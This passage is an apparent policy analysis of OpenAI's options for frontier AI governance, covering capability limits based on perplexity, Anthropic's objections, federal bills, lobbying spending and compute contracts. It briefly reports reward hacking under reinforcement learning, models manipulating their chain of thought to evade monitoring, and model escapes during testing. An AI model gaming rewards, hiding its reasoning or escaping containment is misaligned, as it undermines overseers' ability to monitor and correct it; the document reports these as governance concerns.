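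The White House has since given the six companies until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI will therefore have to decide how much an outsider may see, and it will have to do so more than nine months before it has to choose how the race should end.

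These requirements are useful, but they cover how a company manages its work and don't limit how capable its models may become. A lab could have a safety team, an auditor and an attentive board and still train the most powerful model it could afford.

The federal government also tests models. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the administration before release, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation leading the evaluations. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept the details confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't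 tell what the government tests for or what happens if a model does badly.

None of this applies to Chinese labs working in China. Days after his summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The G20's members, including the US and China, have endorsed non-binding principles that discourage new AI regulators. Congress could impose stricter rules in the US, but none of the main bills is law. Even a strict American law would leave US labs worried about foreign competitors, a concern that an international agency would address.

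### The labs' own regulator

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be another layer of rules, this time from the companies themselves. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. A federal agency supervises that regulator, which can fine members or expel them, and expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public. But an AI lab that disliked a ruling from the new authority could leave, unless the government made membership compulsory.

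The founders disagree over who should test the models, and both sides have good arguments. If the authority ran the tests itself, it could use the same methods on every lab and build expertise that outside groups struggle to afford. But the labs would probably pay its bills and help choose its leaders, so it would be judging its own founders' work. Its knowledge of every lab's unreleased models would also make it an attractive target for spies.

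Independent evaluators would be freer to embarrass a lab, provided the lab couldn't choose who evaluated it. Financial auditing shows the danger. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from Enron for other work. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress set up a public board to inspect auditors.

A sensible compromise would have outsiders run the tests, with the authority assigning testers to labs and checking their work. Who picks the tester probably matters more than who employs them, because a company that picks its own can look for a lenient one. The White House Accord also has this problem, since companies hire their own auditors under it.

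### The November proposal

The proposal that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November goes further than the Accord because it would limit the models themselves. Its first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each new capability threshold. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes both principles in full.

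The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

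OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for keeping several labs in competition, on the grounds that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The labs would go on competing, but none could exceed an agreed ceiling until it had met the conditions. If it worked, this would avoid both a merger and single-firm dominance.

The proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, but it is a little harsh, because the company had already published a possible way to measure progress, along with its own results.

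The competition law that impedes a merger could also apply to a joint promise to hold back. Labs would face less legal risk if each adopted a limit independently, or if the government sponsored the agreement.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

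Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For N tokens with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N]

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

- The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079.
- Their average is 1.386.
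- The exponential of 1.386 is 4, so the perplexity is 4.

On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers often quote the average before the last step, here 1.386, and call it the loss. They call it the pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

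The better a model predicts a text, the less space the text takes to store. With an ideal code, a token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three for 1/8. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a compressor on a vast amount of data. In his view, most of the other methods labs use make use of that intelligence but don't create it.

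Loss also has the practical advantage that labs can forecast it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in computing power when researchers used the extra power well. A lab could therefore estimate before a training run whether the model would cross a limit on loss, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a trained model.

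Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would also still work when researchers found ways to train equally good models with less computation. A METR staff member made a similar point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

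That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. The change seems small, given that it separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This is a serious problem for anyone setting a limit, because the past curve doesn't show what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do.

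The curve isn't smooth either. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more useful. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by improving what it did after pretraining. Loss then began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model is further ahead than GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

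Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. This was a real concession from a company that says it can't give ground to its rivals, though sharing information is easier than giving up a model.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, called Pachocki's article valuable and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, labs can manipulate it, and a limit on it could push them towards a more dangerous kind of training.

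His data support the first objection well. The table compares the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.90, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

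The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap, using models with public weights. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading labs, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not be. Labs facing a cap would probably put more money into the methods it didn't cover, so the slowdown could be smaller.

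The earlier example illustrates Kaplan's worry about manipulation. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64 for the whole text. If another model split the same text into two tokens and also gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but a lab could still change its score by choosing different training data or a different test format.

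Each lab also tests its models on its own private code, so the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared, but the numbers can't be compared directly. An outside body could make the numbers comparable by running the same secret text through every lab's models. The labs would need to trust that body with access to their unreleased models.

Kaplan's last objection is the most important, because a badly chosen limit could do harm. If labs can't improve pretraining, they will expand reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to get a good score in ways its developers don't want.

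Pachocki's September essay suggests an answer, though he wrote it before this exchange. OpenAI monitors a model mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely on this less and less, partly because better pretraining was making models much smarter even without written reasoning. A limit on pretraining would therefore slow the kind of progress that is hardest to see. But he also wrote that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and more reinforcement learning could make that worse, so Kaplan's objection still holds, at least for a limit based on loss alone.

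The two companies are closer than they look from the argument over perplexity. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested common limits based on loss "and other measurements", not loss alone. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the labs, an idea that appears in neither of OpenAI's November posts.

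OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan's objections publicly. Pachocki has kept to the general idea, telling MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief.

Perplexity is also an odd way to make the comparison between AI and people that Altman and Brockman's first principle requires. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat the people they tested. By that standard, AI passed humans years ago. Perplexity can show how far a model has moved beyond earlier models, but someone still has to judge how far ahead of people it is.

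### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic is trying a different way to slow down. Hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, the phrase Altman had used with his own staff. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei acknowledged he had earlier called for 60. It had also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

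A waiting period is easier to check than a capability threshold, because an auditor only needs to know when the lab finished a model and when it started using the model for research. But the wait ends after 14 days whether or not the model is safe. OpenAI's thresholds would be better if somebody set them, because in principle they would stay in force until a lab had proved its safeguards.

Anthropic has also set January 2027 as the date for its policy on the speed of AI research, about nine months before OpenAI's deadline. If that policy includes firm limits, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it can't act because its rivals won't.

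### A fourth path, a first step or a delay?

The November proposal isn't yet a fourth path. To end the race, the labs would need a common test, inspectors they all trusted and some consequence for cheating. Those are most of the things an international agency would provide. The 2023 idea of capping yearly improvement needed the same three things.

It is better understood as an unfinished first step towards an agency. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wanted labs' voluntary safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. An agency would need a way to decide when a lab had to stop, and OpenAI has begun to work on one. Arrangements already under way could supply some of the missing parts. The auditor that OpenAI must hire under the White House Accord could check its measurements, and the Standards Authority could introduce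 a common test. OpenAI has linked perplexity to the Accord's promise of shared standards, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. These arrangements would cover only American labs at first, but governments could later extend them.

The proposal also gives Altman a convenient way to put off choosing, because it has no timetable and discussions about the right measure could easily last beyond October 2027. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it was still working with other labs and had not ruled out an agency.

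The company could dispel that suspicion without waiting for anyone. It could set a provisional limit on its own loss curve and say what its monitoring must achieve before it goes past that limit. Pachocki believes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, which suggests that the first limit should be close to the models OpenAI is training now.

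## How would each choice change OpenAI's lobbying?

OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory safety rules, supports a common set of state laws until Congress acts, and promotes US-led standards abroad. It could continue all of this if it backed neither an agency nor a merger. To seriously back an agency, it would have to ask for a treaty and for inspection powers that it has recently avoided requesting. To back a merger, it would have to seek an exemption from competition law, even though it has told politicians that safety rules shouldn't weaken competition.

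### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI spent $1.2 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, its highest quarterly total yet, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which puts Anthropic at just under $2 million.

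Spending rose again over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them from July to September, 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. (The group seems to count more than Stan does, perhaps including fees to outside lobbying firms. Its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, and Stan's imply no more than $5.2 million.)

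These are small sums for companies that take in billions of dollars a year.

### Political committees

Much more money goes into elections. By June 2026 Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate to candidates). That was about a third of what it had raised, according to The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that accuses the super PAC of trying to block strong safety laws. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI now says it supports. In July the super PAC still had $31 million ready for the midterm elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

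Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. Amodei gave $1 million to a linked super PAC.

OpenAI says that Brockman's donations are personal. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the post at issue in the staff dispute with Brockman, the company said it had never given money to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and did not direct Leading the Future. But Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, was among those who advised on setting up the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The article also says people in AI policy circles think he picked one of the group's leaders, though this is weaker evidence.

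In September the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) named OpenAI among the companies and executives that had together given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. This may not contradict OpenAI's statement, which didn't mention nonprofits and covered its giving only up to June. OpenAI could clear this up by listing every political group it has funded.

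### How OpenAI's position has moved

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes OpenAI as openly supporting licensing at that time. But in Europe the company was lobbying for a lighter AI Act. It had told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not in themselves count as "high-risk", a category that carries strict duties.

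In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should set such rules, rather than the states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI then asked Washington for very little regulation. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework instead, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". That August, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer.

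The company's position in 2026 is much stronger. In its 3 June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) called for a federal framework requiring government testing of the most capable models. It still wanted preemption of state laws on the same risks, but only once that framework was in place. It also noted that it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports similar laws across states, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes it as a backup plan for getting laws "the industry can live with" while Congress is deadlocked. Lehane gives a similar account in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), where he asked states to limit themselves to published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave national security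 to federal experts.

On 9 September Lehane endorsed four more California bills. Two would set rules for the people who assess and audit AI, one would protect children who use companion chatbots, and one would require gene-synthesis companies to screen for biological threats. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these and had changed its mind because models had become so much more capable.

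### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

That is a defeat for the industry. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Technology companies have since lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

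Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. The original bill set heavier duties for larger developers and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has now revised it without Obernolte's formal support. In September Lehane backed the original bill's independent audits, the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

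Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would set up a licensing system that bars the release of an advanced model until the government approves it. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

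OpenAI has asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which sounds similar (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But a gate could mean only that someone must test the model before release, while under MONITOR the government must also agree to the release.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal use and again before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

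The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the draft passed. Even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. The government's emergency powers to halt work would start much sooner.

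Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft of its own. According to Long, labs would have at least two independent safety assessments a year, and the Commerce Department could stop a lab from training or using a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. California's SB 53, which OpenAI supports, uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, so it would be hard for OpenAI to object to Anthropic's thresholds. It could still object to the power to halt training.

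| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to stop a lab | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Backed audits in the original; none apparent on the revision |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | None apparent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Government could block releases and limit growth in capabilities | None apparent |
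| Anthropic's draft | Independent assessors | Commerce Department could halt training or use | None apparent |

OpenAI's silence on MONITOR and SAFE means little so far, since both texts are only days old. In September, OpenAI was the AI company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

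OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules suggests what changes it would seek. OpenAI wants CAISI to be the main federal body for frontier safety, which fits all three bills fairly well, but it also wants an industry of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this industry would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier labs, the government could perhaps do the work faster and more independently. The institute also criticises the blueprint for reducing liability to a single principle. The SAFE draft has government testers and a detailed liability rule, so OpenAI would probably find it the hardest of the three to support as written.

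### Would the rules protect the leading labs?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose rules like those in Anthropic's draft. According to Long, they argue that such rules would place too great a burden on new developers and amount to regulatory capture, where an industry's leaders shape regulation to suit themselves. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Meta would have to obey the rules and Nvidia sells fewer chips if labs train less, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

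Suppose that audits, security and reporting cost $50 million a year (all figures in this example are invented). A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Forkast makes a related argument that OpenAI's proposals would create a "regulatory moat".

The usual reply is to exempt start-ups, as OpenAI proposes. A challenger would lose the exemption once it reached the frontier, but a company that can spend $1 billion on training a model can also afford to spend $50 million on safety.

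Capture is a greater risk when the leading labs write the standards or choose the auditors. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. OpenAI could answer most of Zuckerberg and Huang's objection by accepting both requests, but the second would mean giving up preemption.

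### Lobbying for an agency

If OpenAI backed an international agency, it would have to press the US government to negotiate a treaty, because it can't negotiate with China itself. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all 100 vote, so Democrats couldn't approve one alone. OpenAI would first have to persuade President Trump, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the State Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent might be the most useful ally, because he already discusses AI incidents with China.

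The company would also have to change how it talks about China. In July Lehane wrote about using America's lead to support a "US-led democratic AI stack". He quoted Altman's proposal in the Financial Times for a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. This offer of access is the closest OpenAI has come to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China is unlikely to accept inspections from a US-led body. OpenAI would also have to drop its September assurance that its standards would not require licences or approvals.

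A treaty would need American legislation to support it, and the evaluators in the SAFE draft could provide much of what the United States would need to take part. If OpenAI lobbied against resident evaluators in the United States while campaigning for an international agency, it would be opposing part of its own plan.

Quarterly lobbying reports would give some early evidence of a change. Companies must list the subjects and bills they lobbied on and the agencies they contacted. Axios found that OpenAI's subjects in the second quarter of 2026 were copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. New entries for arms control or AI treaties, along with contact with the State Department, would suggest a real change. The report for July to September 2027 is due on 20 October, just after Altman's deadline. But companies don't have to disclose which side they took, so OpenAI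 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in favour of inspections would be better evidence.

### Lobbying for a merger

A corporate merger would almost certainly fail the ordinary antitrust tests, so OpenAI would need to persuade the House and Senate Judiciary committees to write an exemption. It would also want support from the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission. State attorneys general can bring antitrust cases too, so the exemption would have to protect the labs from those cases. A government project would need money from the appropriations committees and a department to run it, probably Energy or Defense.

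A merger would require OpenAI to abandon more of its public argument than an agency would. The first principle in its June agenda is to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". In September Lehane wrote that public rules should reduce the concentration of power without weakening competition or entrenching incumbents. OpenAI could argue that a merged lab under public control would reduce the concentration of power, but it would struggle to claim that combining the leading labs preserved competition.

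Lobbying on antitrust would not by itself show that OpenAI wanted a merger, because AI labs might need legal protection just to agree on a pause or share safety research. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the labs were already discussing antitrust in October. A bill that named the labs or allowed them to combine their frontier research would be much clearer evidence, as would a merger notice to California's attorney general, if he made it public.

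### Lobbying for neither

If OpenAI backed neither, it could keep its current lobbyists and most of its requests. It would deal mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would house the new regulator under all three bills, and with CAISI, congressional committees and state governments. It would also try to influence the minimum standards for internal controls that are due in January under the White House Accord.

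OpenAI could do this in two ways. It could keep asking for mandatory national rules, and would then have to drop only its promise to seek global standards for when development should slow or stop. Or it could fall back on voluntary standards and light federal rules, and abandon Lehane's argument that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments".

The second would probably show up in the details of bills. OpenAI might support preemption in return for weak duties, as it did in 2025, or ask Congress to replace approval with disclosure. Written comments to CAISI and testimony on MONITOR or SAFE would be better evidence of this than spending totals, which can rise whether a company supports or opposes a bill.

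### Does supporting global rules cost OpenAI nothing?

OpenAI's critics can argue that it calls for global rules because they are far off, while it opposes rules that would bind it sooner. Its record up to 2025 fits this argument well. In 2023 it proposed a world authority while trying to soften Europe's AI Act. In 2024 it told California to leave AI rules to the federal government, which was not about to impose any, and it later asked the federal government for a voluntary scheme.

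The charge is weaker for 2026. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. Lehane also wants the law to require labs to notify an organisation if their models breach its security during testing and materially affect its systems. After the summer's escapes, that rule would embarrass OpenAI and possibly cost it money.

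But a lab can keep training while it undergoes audits and reports incidents. OpenAI has not yet endorsed an American bill that would let the government stop training, although Lehane says it expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It will have a chance to support such a bill in the next Congress. Its critics' charge will no longer hold if OpenAI backs a government power to halt its own training without demanding preemption or waiting for a treaty, but they will have a strong case if it says that only an international body should have that power.

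## How would each choice affect OpenAI's partners and contracts?

OpenAI has signed contracts for more than $700 billion of computing power, and some of its biggest suppliers are also its biggest investors. None of the published terms stops it from campaigning for an agency or a merger, but acting on either could be expensive. If an agency slowed training, OpenAI could end up paying for idle computers. A merger would combine its contracts with those of rivals that have many of the same backers. If OpenAI backed neither, its partners could carry on much as before, although another escape could still bring a sudden halt.

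### The computing commitments

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had signed $730.4 billion in computing contracts, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That total is the sum of announced deals with five suppliers.

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not public |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public |
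| Amazon | $138 billion | Not public |
| CoreWeave | Up to about $22.4 billion | In part |
| Cerebras | More than $20 billion | In part |

The Oracle contract lasts five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). Amazon's figure combines an earlier $38 billion deal with another $100 billion over eight years, index.vn reports. The total leaves out chips that OpenAI buys directly. It also leaves out a deal that became public a month after Altman's talk, with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

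OpenAI has not yet published a filing that describes these contracts, so much about them is guesswork. The best public evidence is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which Altman signed in May 2025, although CoreWeave removed the prices and several time limits before publishing it. Microsoft and OpenAI have published only summaries of their agreement. Outsiders know how much the Oracle contract is worth and how long it lasts, but not what happens if OpenAI wants to buy less than it agreed to.

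Anthropic's filings show that its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to make minimum payments even if it doesn't use the computers, according to AIStockWire. Amazon and Microsoft may well have asked OpenAI for similar terms, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The October version, set out in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announced that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and an independent panel confirmed it. OpenAI would then also stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

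Under the April version, the payments no longer depend on AGI. According to Microsoft's *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026), they continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total that neither company has announced. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure.

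The AGI clause no longer affects the payments, but it may still limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The October agreement gave Microsoft that access until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement mentions neither the access rights nor the panel, so both may still exist, and Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026) may be wrong that the whole clause is dead.

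The change removes a small obstacle to slowing down. Under the old terms, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft once it reached AGI, which gave it a financial reason to get there early. Microsoft still has an interest in OpenAI's growth, since it would lose 20 cents for every dollar of sales OpenAI lost to a slowdown, unless the payments were going to reach their limit anyway.

In October 2025 the two companies had also agreed that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds" well above what systems used at the time. The thresholds are secret, and they may not have survived the April changes. Still, OpenAI has already negotiated a cap on computing power with another developer.

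### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Directions on Microsoft says Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. They still hadn't completed that agreement in January 2026, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Compute Agreement With Cerebras Systems*. In February, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each in OpenAI. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, the data centre programme that includes the Oracle contract.

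A slowdown would hurt a company like Nvidia twice, by reducing its sales and by making its OpenAI shares less valuable.

Some partners have given OpenAI stock or the right to buy it. CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of its stock as part of their first deal (CoreWeave, 2025). The chipmaker AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. Those shares would have been worth roughly $26 billion at AMD's share price just before the deal, about $165.

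OpenAI must earn those shares by buying chips. According to OpenAI, the first batch depends on its deploying 1 gigawatt of chips, and later batches depend on its purchases rising to as much as 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by 5 October 2030, so if a long slowdown pushed purchases past that date, it would lose the shares that depended on them.

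### Letting inspectors in

The CoreWeave contract makes voluntary inspections harder than inspections required by law. It treats the company's services, prices and order forms as its confidential information. OpenAI could show an inspector its own models and training records, but it would probably need CoreWeave's permission to reveal how the data centre worked.

If a court or a government body with jurisdiction orders disclosure, either company can hand over what the law requires, after trying to give the other a chance to object. A voluntary agency would therefore need permission from CoreWeave, and probably from other suppliers, but an agency backed by American law would not.

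The contract also lets CoreWeave record how much of its capacity is in use, as long as the records reveal nothing about OpenAI's data. An inspector could compare those records with the training runs OpenAI declared.

Government work is more sensitive. The US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. The department would almost certainly not let foreign inspectors into those networks. OpenAI has published only extracts from the 2026 agreement.

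Inspectors could examine OpenAI's models without seeing what the military does with them, because OpenAI trains the models in commercial data centres before customers use them. An AI agency could exempt military use, much as IAEA inspections exclude American defence sites. The exemption would have to leave out training, or a lab could avoid inspection by calling a training run a defence project.

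The US government would still have to approve foreign inspectors' access, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The Pentagon might also object. According to a headline in The Information, Pentagon official Emil Michael has threatened export controls if AI labs don't cooperate with the government. OpenAI would be unwise to admit foreign inspectors without the Pentagon's agreement.

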